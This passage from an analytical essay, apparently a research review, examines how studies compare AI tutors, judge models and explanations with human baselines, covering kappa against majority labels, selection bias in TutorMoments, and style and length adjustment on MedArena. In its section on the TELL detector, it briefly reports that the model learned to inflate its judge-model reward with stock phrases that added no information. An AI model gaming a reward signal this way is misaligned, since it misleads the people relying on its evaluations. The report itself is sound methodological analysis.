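Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is $(0.745 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.49$. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three raters are right:

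$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 93.9\%$$

With balanced labels, the kappa between two independent sources that are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ simplifies to $(2a-1)(2b-1)$. For a judge that is right 97% of the time, this gives the following results:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| A fourth rater, also right 85% of the time, with the majority | 80.7% | 0.61 |
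| The judge with one rater | 82.9% | 0.66 |
| The judge with the majority | 91.3% | 0.83 |
| A judge that is always right, with the majority | 93.9% | 0.88 |

This judge is better than the raters, but the gap between its 0.83 and their 0.49 exaggerates the difference. A fourth rater no better than the other three would already reach 0.61 when compared with their majority, so more than a third of the gap comes from comparing the judge with a majority instead of with individuals. A fair test compares people with a majority too. The leave-one-out check in the contract-law study did this by comparing both the judge and each professor with the majority of the other professors.

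The labels in MisconceptDialogue are less balanced, which changes the predicted kappa. If the published kappas between annotators use two categories, then by the same reasoning a fourth annotator would reach a kappa of about 0.65 to 0.68 with the majority. All four judges scored higher, so they were probably more reliable than a typical annotator at this task, but by a smaller margin than the published kappas suggest.

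Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in English-language teaching in *L2-Bench*. Practitioners decided whether answers to teaching tasks met specific criteria. Krippendorff's alpha among the practitioners was 0.362, while the judge model's kappa with their majority was 0.746. Edgell and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because agreement with a consensus is "mechanically higher". Their main result also requires a majority of at least two thirds, which probably removes some of the most disputed cases.

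Another check is to look only at items on which people were unanimous. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond correlation*, using a task in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another. Over all items, agreement between Claude 3 Sonnet and the human majority had an alpha of 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 between people. But on 11% of the items on which all five people agreed, the model's answer differed from theirs. Comparing the model's alpha with the people's on these items would be unfair, since selecting unanimous items guarantees a human alpha of 1. The 11% is still useful, because disagreement among the five people can't explain it. Lee, Woo and colleagues don't report such a figure for their judges.

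### When raters apply different standards

The worked example assumes that each dialogue has a right answer and that a rater who disagrees with it has made a mistake. This is reasonable when judging whether the student found the correct limit, but less so when judging whether a reply is caring or how much a tutor should reveal.

Suppose three teachers make no mistakes but don't all apply the same standard. Anna and Ben count a dialogue as a success if the student can explain the idea. Carla also requires the right number, but she is more lenient about the explanation. Anna and Ben always agree, and Carla agrees with them on 62% of dialogues. If each teacher passes half of the dialogues, the three pairwise kappas are 1, 0.24 and 0.24, and their average is again 0.49.

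In this case, the majority verdict follows Anna and Ben's standard. A judge that applies the same standard with a few random errors can again have a kappa of 0.83 with the majority, but its kappa with Carla would be only about 0.2. A department that shares Carla's view would disagree with the judge on about 40% of dialogues, despite the high published kappa.

Researchers can often tell whether raters hold different standards or make random mistakes by publishing the kappa for each pair of raters and for the judge with each rater. These values should be similar if raters make independent mistakes at similar rates, but some pairs will agree much more than others if raters hold different standards. This only works if the same people rate many of the same items.

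Clearer instructions can also help. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had people and 13 language models classify political texts. When a model disagreed with a person, the model could be wrong, the person could be wrong, or both readings could be defensible. After the researchers clarified a vague definition, people agreed more with one another and with the models, so some of the original disagreement had come from the definition. If teachers still disagree after the instructions are clarified, they may value different things.

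*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* treats that last case as one with several correct ratings, which a single consensus label hides.

The 2025 paper recommends designing both the rating task and the measure of agreement with this possibility in mind. Edgell and colleagues likewise treat disagreement among practitioners as information about a complex skill rather than as noise. But they cite their judge's agreement with the majority as strong evidence of validity. If the minority's verdicts contain information about teaching, a judge that reproduces the majority's verdicts loses that information.

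### How the success criterion changed the results

Lee, Woo and colleagues scored the same 2,250 dialogues in three ways. Exact matching required the expected answer to appear in the student's reply. Numeric extraction checked for the right number, within a small tolerance. The third method used a judge model, GPT-5-mini, to assess whether the student had understood.

| Criterion | Successful dialogues |
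|---|---|
| Exact matching | 42.1% |
| Numeric extraction | 45.8% |
| Judge model | 81.3% |

The other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 (75.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (78.2%), gave results similar to GPT-5-mini's. The 39-point gap between exact matching and GPT-5-mini is much larger than any difference between tutors or teaching strategies in the study.

GPT-5-mini passed 949 dialogues that exact matching failed. In 222 of them, numeric extraction found the right answer, so exact matching had probably failed them only because of how the student wrote the answer. The other 727 failed both automatic tests. Some of these students may have given a correct answer in words, and others may have understood the idea but made an arithmetic slip, which the judge had instructions to forgive. The paper doesn't separate these two groups, although a teacher preparing students for an exam would want to treat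 them differently.

Like the judges, the annotators were told to assess understanding, not just the number. Their agreement with the judges therefore supports 81% as an estimate of how often the simulated students showed understanding, but not as the share who solved the new problem, which is how the paper defines success.

The choice of criterion also affects which tutor looks best. Qwen-2.5-7B came first of the five tutors on exact matching but third on GPT-5-mini's scores, though the differences between these tutors are small and could be due to chance. When the researchers added two stronger tutors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, success rose by only 1 point on exact matching but by 5 to 6 points on the judges' scores. On the judge's scores, tutoring worked best for conceptual misconceptions (89.9%) and worst for factual ones (73.2%), but this difference almost disappeared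 with exact matching.

A further experiment raises doubts about what all three criteria measure. The researchers told some tutors the student's actual misconception and others a wrong one. GPT-5-mini judged tutoring successful in 76.6% of dialogues with the correct diagnosis and 80.8% with the wrong one, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after almost any reasonable conversation. Without tutoring, the student with the misconception succeeded only 6.6% of the time. But if generic tutoring is enough to correct a simulated student, even a judge that agrees perfectly with people can't show which tutor would be better at correcting a real one.

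## What the human baseline stands for in programming help and live tutoring

Whether a model beats "the human" depends on which human work the researchers collected. The law professors in the contracts study had three minutes per answer, while GDPval's professionals spent almost seven hours on a task. Two 2026 studies show how much this matters in teaching. In one, most current models score between two sets of human answers to the same programming questions. The other tests models on moments from live mathematics tutoring, and experienced teachers chose many of these moments because the human tutor had done badly.

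### Two sets of human answers to the same questions

Students in an introductory Python course asked 1,140 questions on the course's online platform in one semester. Van Mullem and colleagues drew 200 of them at random, dropped 30 for reasons such as privacy or missing context, and used the remaining 170 to compare models with the course's educators.

Educators had answered 134 of these questions during the semester, each for a student who was stuck at that moment. In the exchange about degrees and radians described at the start, the student asked for help at 23:38 and the educator replied at 23:41. Later, one of the course's supervising assistants wrote reference answers to all 170 questions for the study. This expert tested the suggested fix whenever a question was about the student's own code, and wrote every answer as a summary of the problem followed by guidance for the student.

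A judge model then scored the educators' replies and the models' answers from 0 to 5 by how well they matched the teaching points in the reference answer. The educators averaged 2.93. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.34, and Gemma 27B, a small open-weight model from 2024, averaged 1.82. Among the recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only GPT-5 mini scored below the educators. Under the rubric, a score of 3 is good enough to show a student. About 65% of the educators' replies scored at least 3, compared with 82% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers.

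The paper calls the educators' replies the "best available human" baseline and concludes that models outperform human educators at this task. But humans also wrote the reference answers, which would score 5 by definition. The result shows that the models' answers were closer to those one educator wrote for the study than were the replies educators gave students during the semester. A second expert with the same time and instructions wouldn't have scored 5 either, because two good answers rarely make exactly the same points. Van Mullem and colleagues recommend having several experts write reference answers independently, but they had only one, so how high a careful human would score is unknown.

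The quick replies are still the right baseline for the researchers' purpose. Their tool drafts a reply for an educator to edit and send, and the alternative to that draft is what the educator would have written late at night. But the quick replies are a poor baseline for the claim that models explain programming better than teachers can.

The comparison also favoured the models in ways unrelated to time. The researchers tried many versions of the models' prompt on the same questions and kept the one whose answers best matched the reference answers. The educators had never seen the rubric or the reference answers.

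The models also answered 36 questions that no educator answered, because the student had solved the problem alone or no longer needed help. These questions may have been easier, but they can't explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Flash would have had to average about 4.9 on them if it had only matched the educators on the other 134. If it averaged 4 on them, its lead would shrink from 0.41 points to about 0.23 on the shared questions.

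### What a reference answer cannot reward

The judge's agreement with an expert (weighted kappa 0.66, Pearson correlation 0.82) was measured on 100 model-written answers, so it doesn't show how accurately the judge scores educators' replies, which look quite different. For example, the reply about radians begins "These statements have no effect", and the educator had attached it to the relevant line of the student's program. The judge's prompt contains only the two answers, without the question or the code, so it doesn't show which statements the educator meant.

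The expert who provided the comparison scores also saw only the two answers. The agreement figures therefore measure whether the judge's and expert's scores match on how much the two texts overlap. They don't measure whether the answer would help the student, which the rubric can get wrong in two ways.

First, it takes points off for good advice that the reference answer leaves out. One model's answer to the radians question gave the correct fix and added that the program should round the final distance instead of cutting off the decimals. The judge took off a point, giving the answer a 4, because the extra advice was unrelated to the radians problem, and the expert did the same. But the student needed that advice, because the exercise requires a rounded distance and the student's code cuts off the decimals. With only the radians fixed, the program prints 8947 km for the example in the exercise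 instead of the correct 8948.

Second, the rubric penalizes hints that are deliberately incomplete. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes good tutoring as a series of hints that hold back the answer so that the student stays in control of the task, though too little help can frustrate the student. An educator might have asked only, "What does your program do with the value that `math.radians` returns?" The judge found two core points in the reference answer, that the student must assign the value and that it is otherwise lost. The question includes neither, so it would get a 2 at most and count as unfit to show a student. The score also covers only one message, so the educator gets no credit for what a second message would have added.

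### Whether judge models recognize the same idea in other words

A judge has to recognize the reference's ideas even when an answer puts them in different words. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on two kinds of writing by teachers: notes on pupils' reasoning in mathematics lessons and feedback on essays. Experts read three texts about the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others, ignoring tone and length. Ten mathematics educators made 640 such choices and seven English teachers made 458. Judge models then did the same task.

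The judge models came closer to the experts' choices than any other automatic method. On the lesson notes, the phrase-matching score BLEU did no better than giving each text an equal chance. But the judges were dependable only when the answer was fairly obvious. On items experts rated easy, GPT-4.1 picked the same text as the majority about 70% of the time. On hard items, it did so 25% of the time for essay feedback and either 35% or 44% of the time for lesson notes (the paper gives both figures). Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The hard-item figures are rough because they appear to rest on about 20 items each.

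An earlier version of the paper, by Nam and colleagues (2025), gives a human benchmark. The researchers used the choices to rank pairs of texts by similarity. GPT-4.1's ranking correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.68 for lesson notes and 0.62 for essay feedback. Rankings made from random resamples of the experts' choices correlated with it at 0.81 and 0.91. This benchmark is probably too high, because a resample reuses the choices it is compared with, and a second panel of experts would agree less. Still, the gap for essay feedback is large enough that GPT-4.1 very likely missed distinctions the English teachers agreed on.

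Programming replies should be easier to compare than essay feedback, because a reply usually either identifies the bug or doesn't. The judge in the programming study should therefore be good at spotting answers that miss the problem entirely. Its accuracy on finer distinctions is less certain, and the comparison with educators depends on those distinctions. Under the rubric, one added or missing detail lowers the score by one point, so a lead of 0.41 points is equivalent to less than half a detail per answer.

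Giving the judge more context might not help much. Nam and colleagues found that background information about the lesson made no real difference to GPT-4.1's agreement with experts, and that information about the essay assignment reduced it. The human experts had said they found such information useful.

### Tutoring moments replayed with a model

A reference answer is a sound standard only if the same content is right whenever a student asks. In live tutoring, the right reply also depends on whether the student is struggling or coasting. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues built a benchmark called TutorMoments around choosing a reply that fits the student's situation. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced the benchmark in August 2026.

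The transcripts come from one-to-one online mathematics sessions with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. The tutors were trained volunteers or college students on a work-study programme. Twenty-seven people who had taught mathematics for at least three years read the transcripts and marked moments where the tutor offered, or should have offered, more support or a harder challenge. Several of them then described each moment in their own words, including what the situation called for. A language model turned these descriptions into labels, with 96% accuracy in a check of 200, and the majority label for each moment counted as the right answer.

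When more than one teacher gave a view, they were unanimous on whether a moment called for support 68% of the time, and on whether it called for a challenge 63% of the time. If three teachers had labelled each moment, any two of them would have agreed, on average, about 79% of the time on support and 75% on challenge. The chance-corrected agreement would then be between 0.35 and 0.6, depending on how often teachers say yes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement arose because teachers had different parts of the same passage in mind.

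The test leaves out at least some of the disputed cases, because the researchers dropped moments where the vote was tied. Of 1,536 marked moments, 738 were labeled "support" and 260 "challenge". The test used 520 moments: all 260 challenge moments and a random 260 of the support moments.

For each moment, a model reads the session up to the decision and takes over as tutor for three messages. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the pupil and writes two replies between them. Another Claude model then describes what the tutor did, breaks the description into single actions, and decides whether the tutor gave support, set a challenge or helped too much. A tutor succeeds if it gives support at a support moment, or sets a challenge at a challenge moment, without helping too much. It can do both in the same replay without penalty.

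The models did this with two different prompts. The plain prompt told them to use everything they knew about great tutoring. The "evaluation-aware" prompt explained the choice between support and challenge, and warned against helping too much and missing chances to challenge the pupil. These are the shares of moments that each tutor handled successfully:

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Support, aware prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Challenge, aware prompt |
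|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.831 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 | 0.712 | 0.088 | 0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 | 0.896 | 0.223 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.269 | 0.773 | 0.046 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.181 | 0.738 | 0.023 | 0.404 |
| Human tutors (no prompt) | 0.458 | n/a | 0.182 | n/a |

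The human figures come from the original sessions, scored over five turns from the same points.

With the plain prompt, most models helped too much and hardly ever challenged the pupil. GPT-5.5 successfully challenged the pupil at only 4.6% of the moments that called for it. With the other prompt, every model beat the human tutors on both measures. But that prompt comes close to listing the marking criteria, which the human tutors didn't have, so the plain prompt gives the fairer comparison. With the plain prompt, five of the seven models beat the human tutors on support and two beat them on challenge. The two leads on challenge are only 3 and 4 points, which is within the margin of about 5 points that the human score of 0.182 has from sampling error alone.

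### Why the human tutors scored so low

The teachers who chose the moments had read the whole transcript, so they knew what the human tutor had done and how it turned out. They may have chosen more moments that the tutor handled badly, such as talking over a confused child, because these are much easier to notice. When a tutor asks a good question at the right time, the session runs smoothly and a reader may not notice that there was a decision to make. The challenge moments are especially prone to this bias, because in a typical one a pupil answers correctly and the tutor just moves on to the next problem.

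Suppose tutors handle a share $h$ of all decisions well, and teachers are $r$ times as likely to mark a decision that went badly as one that went well. The share of marked moments that the tutors handled well is then

$$s = \frac{h}{h + r(1-h)}$$

If tutors handle 60% of decisions well and $r$ is 3, they will score only 33% on the marked moments. A model that is as good as the tutors but makes its mistakes at different moments will score about 60%. It will look 27 points better because the teachers selected the moments by looking at the tutors' mistakes, not the model's. If someone picked moments where a model had tutored badly and asked people to take over, the people would have the advantage.

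The same formula shows how strong this effect must be to explain the gaps in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on support with the plain prompt would disappear if badly handled moments were about three times as likely to be marked, which seems quite possible. Claude Opus 4.8's lead on challenge with the aware prompt would disappear only if they were about 22 times as likely, which is hard to believe, so selection probably doesn't explain all of that lead. These calculations assume that the marked moments are no harder for a model than other moments. If they are harder for everyone, the models' scores are also too low, and selection explains less of the gaps.

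Zhang and colleagues say that their data concentrate on missed opportunities and that the human tutors aren't a standard of good practice. Ai2's announcement, *TutorMoments* (2026), adds that the scores are not a claim that AI tutors outperform human teachers. The leaderboard on Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* page repeats the warning next to the human scores, calling the human tutors "a naturalistic reference, not a ceiling". The page's figures of 0.458 and 0.182 are misleading if quoted without that warning.

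The scoring may lower the human figures further. In a test on human sessions, the scoring model found 90% of the cases in which teachers said the tutor gave support, but only 55% of those in which they said the tutor challenged the pupil. It may miss some kinds of challenge more than others. With the aware prompt, models mostly challenged pupils by asking them to explain an answer, which is easy to recognize in a transcript. Human tutors were more likely to step back and let the pupil work alone, which leaves little in the transcript for the scoring model to find. The paper doesn't report separate detection rates for these moves or test the scoring model on the models' sessions.

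The five turns aren't quite equal either. Turns in the original sessions averaged 9.5 words because people were talking. A model can put praise, a hint and a request for an explanation into one written message, which gives it more chances to do what was needed, but also to help too much.

Researchers could remove the selection effect by scoring human tutors at randomly chosen decisions, or by having new human tutors take over at the same 520 points. The second option would also show how much the tutor's experience matters. The people who marked those points were mostly teachers with more than five years' experience, while the tutors they assessed were volunteers and students. If some of those teachers wrote their own replies, the benchmark would have an expert baseline.

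### Describing a human baseline

A study that reports a win over human work should let readers answer these questions:

- Who wrote it? Readers need the authors' role and experience, and how many of them there were. "Educators" could mean student volunteers or professors.
- Who was it for? A reply to a waiting student can rely on the code on the screen and on a second message. An answer written for researchers has to stand alone.
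- How much time did the authors have, and could they look things up or revise? If nobody recorded the time, an estimate is better than nothing.
- What did the authors know about the scoring? If the model's prompt names the criteria, people should get the same instructions, or the study should say that they didn't.
- How did the researchers choose the items, and had anyone seen the human work before choosing them? The study should also report how many items it dropped and how many had no human answer.
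- What did the raters or the judge model get to read? Removing the student's question, the code or the rest of the conversation can hurt one side more than the other.

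## Why raters prefer the model's text

A careful description of the human baseline makes a win rate easier to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the model won. Raters may have chosen the model's text for its accuracy, length, bold type or confident tone, and any of these could produce the same votes. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by adjusting the votes for style, rewriting one side's text, and changing what readers know about the author. The best recent examples come from outside education, but the same methods would work on lesson plans and explanations.

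### Adjusting the votes for style

MedArena is a website where clinicians enter a medical question, see answers from two randomly chosen models and pick the one they prefer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, analysed 1,571 votes by 357 clinicians on 12 models. To separate style from substance, they extended the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f, \qquad z_f \propto \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

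As before, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The new term is a sum over style features, where $f_A$ is the amount of feature $f$ in answer A, $z_f$ is the standardized relative difference between the answers in that feature, and $\gamma_f$ is the feature's weight. Fitting the strengths and weights together estimates how often A would win if both answers had the same measured style. The contract-law study's regression had similar style terms but no strengths. The approach comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which examined why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and found that the ranking changed after adjusting for length and formatting.

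The last column of this table shows what each weight means for an otherwise even pair in which answer A is one standard deviation ahead on the feature:

| Feature | Weight | 95% interval | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.63 | 0.30 to 1.01 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 | 40% |
| Length | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 | 53% |
| Headings | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 | 52% |

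Clinicians tended to choose answers with more bold text and fewer lists. But the weights for these two features are hard to interpret separately, because models often use bold text and lists together. The list feature also counts every asterisk followed by a space, so if the count was literal, it included the end of many bold phrases.

Ratings with and without the adjustment for style had a correlation of 0.96, and Wu and colleagues conclude that style differences don't significantly affect the ranking. They write that Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third. Their table of adjusted ratings leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the order of the ten models it lists changes only in that GPT-4o moves above Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

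The gaps between models changed more than their order did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 257 rating points to 161. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, its predicted win rate against Claude would fall from 81% to 72%. The size of this drop is uncertain because Claude's adjusted rating alone has a margin of about 65 points. But style can have a sizeable effect on win rates even when the ranking is stable.

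### How adjustment can remove quality

The preferred answers on MedArena had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After adjustment for other features, the weight on length was no longer distinguishable from zero, although its interval is still compatible with a 58% chance of winning. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that length adds little to perceived quality. Another 2026 dataset could easily give length a large weight, but even then, subtracting the effect of length from the win rate can be a mistake.

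Suppose raters care only about how many relevant points an answer covers, and each extra point adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning. Model X covers two more points than model Y on average, so X wins about 69% of the time. Each point takes 50 words to explain. Because 50 extra words go with a gain of 0.4 in every pair, a regression that includes length will attribute X's whole advantage to length and give X and Y the same strength. The adjusted win rate will be 50%, which hides X's real advantage. Raters who counted words and ignored the points would cast the same votes, and for them the adjustment would be correct.

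Longer answers are often better, but length is not the same as quality. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which covers a field where researchers can check the answers, the rank correlation between a model's average answer length and its accuracy was about 0.7. An adjustment for length would therefore tend to penalize the more accurate models. Yet GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. The extra length in other models' answers was mostly headings, uncontested steps and background, and mostly did not make those answers more accurate.

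On MedArena, clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Depth and detail take more words, so fully adjusting for length would remove part of what these clinicians said they wanted. Adjusting for tone raises the same problem. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to emotional tone, warns that positive answers may also be better.

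Comparisons between models and teachers would be even harder to adjust. If every model answer contains bold text and no teacher's answer does, the relative difference in bold text is 1 in every pair, whether the model used it once or 30 times. A researcher couldn't tell from the votes on those pairs whether raters liked the bold text or something else the model does. To separate the two, the researcher would need some pairs in which the formatting differs but both answers come from the same type of author.

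### Rewriting the human text

A more direct approach is to give both texts the same style before comparing them. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, tried this with explanations of why a text looks human or AI-written. They trained a model, TELL, to detect AI writing and explain its verdict, for example to a professor who suspects that a student cheated. They compared its explanations of 200 documents with comments by five human experts on each.

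The researchers had a model rewrite the experts' comments in TELL's style, with instructions not to add, remove or change any evidence. Five judge models then ranked the six explanations of each document from most to least convincing. TELL's explanation beat 72.3% of the human comments, and the figure for individual judges ranged from 66.3% to 78.3%. No people judged the explanations, because the researchers couldn't afford it.

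Creo and Ranganath don't report a win rate against the original comments, so the effect of the rewriting is unknown, though it could have helped the human side. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare 200 passages from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The researchers preferred the polished versions, mainly for clarity (an effect of 0.38 standard deviations) and excitement (0.26). The difference in trustworthiness (0.10) was not statistically significant. These effects may be larger than usual because Miletić and Falk picked the pairs from those that differed most. Still, if judge models also rate polished prose higher, TELL's win rate against the unedited comments would have been higher than 72.3%.

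The rewriting could also have hurt the human side by changing what the experts meant. In the published example, one expert's note that a sentence "is 40 words" became "about forty words". The judges had instructions to reward precise, checkable claims, so even this small change could matter. Another expert's remark that the sources were varied became "all over the map", which sounds like a criticism. A third change helped the expert by adding that an opening idiom gives the text a human touch.

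The rewritten comments in this example don't sound much like TELL either. TELL writes in the first person ("I think", "I see"), while most of the rewritten comments are impersonal. TELL's explanations were also longer, averaging 444 characters against 357 for the human comments.

Rewriting also can't remove the advantage TELL gained from its training, in which a judge model rewarded it for credible explanations. TELL learned to call its evidence "a very common strong AI sign", which raised its reward without adding information, and the researchers had to change the judge's instructions. The experts hadn't practiced convincing a judge model. The five judges in the final test were different models, but they may reward similar qualities.

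The 72.3% win rate therefore measures how often judge models preferred TELL's explanations to human observations that a model had reworded. A fuller test would also include the experts' original comments and a version of TELL's explanations in the experts' style. If the win rate stayed the same across all these combinations, wording would be an unlikely cause of the preference.

### Changing what readers know about the author

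Who readers think wrote a text can influence how they judge it, even when the wording is the same. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM or Human?* with 69 readers who knew machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. Each reader saw abstracts of three research papers in three versions: the authors' original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and a version written by Llama from the full paper. The researchers told one group who had written each version and asked the other group to guess.

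Readers guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance would predict. But knowing the author greatly affected which version they preferred. In the informed group, 55% of choices went to the edited abstract. The published figure for both groups together is 45%, which implies about 34% among readers who had to guess. Those readers showed no clear preference for any version.

The labels in this experiment were always true, which leaves two explanations. Readers may have liked the idea of a human author with an AI editor, or the label may have drawn their attention to real improvements they would otherwise have missed. False labels can separate these explanations. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used them with passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of those passages. 556 people and 13 models judged the passages without labels, with correct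 labels and with swapped labels. Both people and models favoured text labelled as human-written, and the models favoured it more strongly.

Most studies of educational content hide the author from raters, so labels can't directly explain the models' wins. Raters may still guess, and one who suspects AI might mark down a story but welcome an abstract that seems well edited. Guessing can also change what raters pay attention to. In their written comments, Akpinar and colleagues' uninformed readers often looked for signs of AI writing, while informed readers said more about evidence and results. Blind studies could test the effect of guessing by asking raters at the end which texts they thought were AI-written, then checking whether those guesses predict their votes.

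### Explanations on a learning dashboard

Length, wording and authorship could all have affected the ratings in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025), a small educational study. A learning dashboard shows students how well they have mastered each skill in a course. Twelve people with university teaching experience rated a dashboard without explanations, with explanations by human teachers, and with explanations by the model Qwen 32B. No students took part. Each version covered two invented students.

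The results are in Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average ratings divided by a standard deviation:

| What the educators rated | Teacher over no explanation | Model over no explanation | Model over teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on what to do next | 2.40 | 3.65 | 0.95 |
| Explanations of the student's skills | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.34 |

On a separate questionnaire about trust in automated systems, the educators also rated the model's version 0.96 higher than the teachers' on how well the system performs. Their ratings of how well they understood the system's purpose differed little or not at all.

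These effects are large but uncertain, because there were only 12 raters. If $d$ uses the standard deviation of the educators' individual differences, a value of 0.96 would mean that about ten of the 12 preferred the model's version, and the 95% interval for $d$ would run from roughly 0.3 to 1.6. That interval accounts only for the choice of educators. The study also compared very few texts, since it used two invented students, and one hurried or awkward explanation by a teacher could have affected all 12 ratings.

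Deriyeva and Paassen describe the model's explanations as "more extensive and detailed" and list imperfections in the teachers' text among the study's limitations. They don't report the length of either text. The model's lead could therefore come from useful detail, length alone, faults in the teachers' text, or some combination. It isn't clear whether the educators knew which explanations came from a model.

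Statistical adjustment can't settle this, because with so few texts any difference in style coincides with the difference in authorship. New ratings of edited versions could:

| New version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Teacher's text, reworded by a model without new points | Wording |
| Teacher's text, padded with sentences that add nothing | Length |
| Model's text, cut to the teacher's main points | Extra detail |
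| Model's text, labelled as the teacher's | Authorship |

If padding raised the ratings as much as the model's extra detail did, the detail would be worth little to these educators. If cutting the detail removed most of the model's lead and padding did nothing, they were probably responding to the information in the detail. For example, they may have liked advice that named the skill to practise first and gave a reason. That result still wouldn't show that the model explains better than teachers can, because a teacher with more time might have supplied the same detail.

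### A preference that people and judge models share

Comparing raters with judge models won't reveal a length bias if both favour longer text, because they will agree with each other. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and 14 judge models rate explanations of why a streaming service recommended a film. The rank correlation between word count and ratings was 0.46 for people and 0.51 for judge models. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read.

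These correlations could come almost entirely from a dislike of one very short kind of explanation, so they don't show that every extra word helped. People rated 100 explanations, 20 each of five kinds. One kind was much shorter than the others, usually a single sentence of about 28 words, and contained the least information. It gave only the link that the recommendation system had actually used, such as a shared genre, and received the lowest average ratings from both groups. If those 20 explanations were the shortest and lowest-rated of the 100, and length made no difference among the other 80, the rank correlation would still be 0.48.

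More worryingly, the explanations that human raters liked most were made up. The prompts had told the writing model nothing about the viewer's history or how the system worked, so it invented the reasons. These explanations scored 3.63 out of 5 with people and 3.55 with judge models, while the accurate short ones scored 3.12 and 2.61. The human raters were imagining themselves as the viewer, so they had little chance to notice that the reasons were invented. A teacher who reads an explanation outside their own subject may be in a similar position.

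In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found a related problem when they tested answers with deliberate flaws. Crowdworkers, experts and judge models all tended to prefer answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

A shared preference can produce agreement by itself. If people's ratings correlate with length at $r_P$ and a judge's at $r_J$, and they have nothing else in common, their ratings will still correlate with each other at

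$$r_{PJ} = r_P \times r_J = 0.46 \times 0.51 \approx 0.23$$

The formula is for ordinary correlations, so this is only approximate for the film study. Now suppose that a judge's observed correlation with people is 0.40. The correlation that remains after removing the part linked to length is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.23}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.46^2)(1 - 0.51^2)}} \approx 0.22$$

so almost half of the apparent agreement is gone. This calculation has the same weakness as the adjustment on MedArena. If longer explanations really are better, it removes agreement about quality as well.

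Agreement with human raters is still a reasonable test of whether a model judge can predict people's preferences, but a poor test of whether those preferences reflect anything beyond style. To test that, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from either group's overall impression, such as a list of factual errors checked by a specialist.

### What an unexplained remainder means

Models often still win more than half of their comparisons after an adjustment for style. As in the contract-law study, this remaining advantage can reflect unmeasured style as well as content, so it shows only that the measured features don't fully explain the votes.

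Suppose a model and teachers write equally good content, but the model wins 75% of comparisons because raters like its warm tone. Researchers measure warmth by counting encouraging phrases, which captures half of the effect. Adjusting for this count reduces the model's lead from 1.10 to 0.55 on the log-odds scale, which gives an adjusted win rate of 63%. The researchers might attribute the remaining 13 points above 50% to content, although content contributed nothing. In the earlier example with models X and Y, the adjusted win rate was 50% although content was responsible for the whole lead. An adjusted win rate can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what content contributes, and researchers can't tell which from the votes alone.

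For the same reason, the AI tutor's puzzling win on conciseness in the tutoring study doesn't prove that it taught more efficiently.

To show that content matters to raters, researchers have to change the content and keep the style the same. They could replace one exception in a model's answer about contract law with a sentence of similar length that adds nothing, or introduce a subtle mistake into a worked example. If raters then choose the answer less often, they are responding to its content, and the size of the drop shows how much that point mattered to them. If the votes don't change, the raters either didn't notice the difference or didn't care.

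## Whether the preferred explanation teaches better

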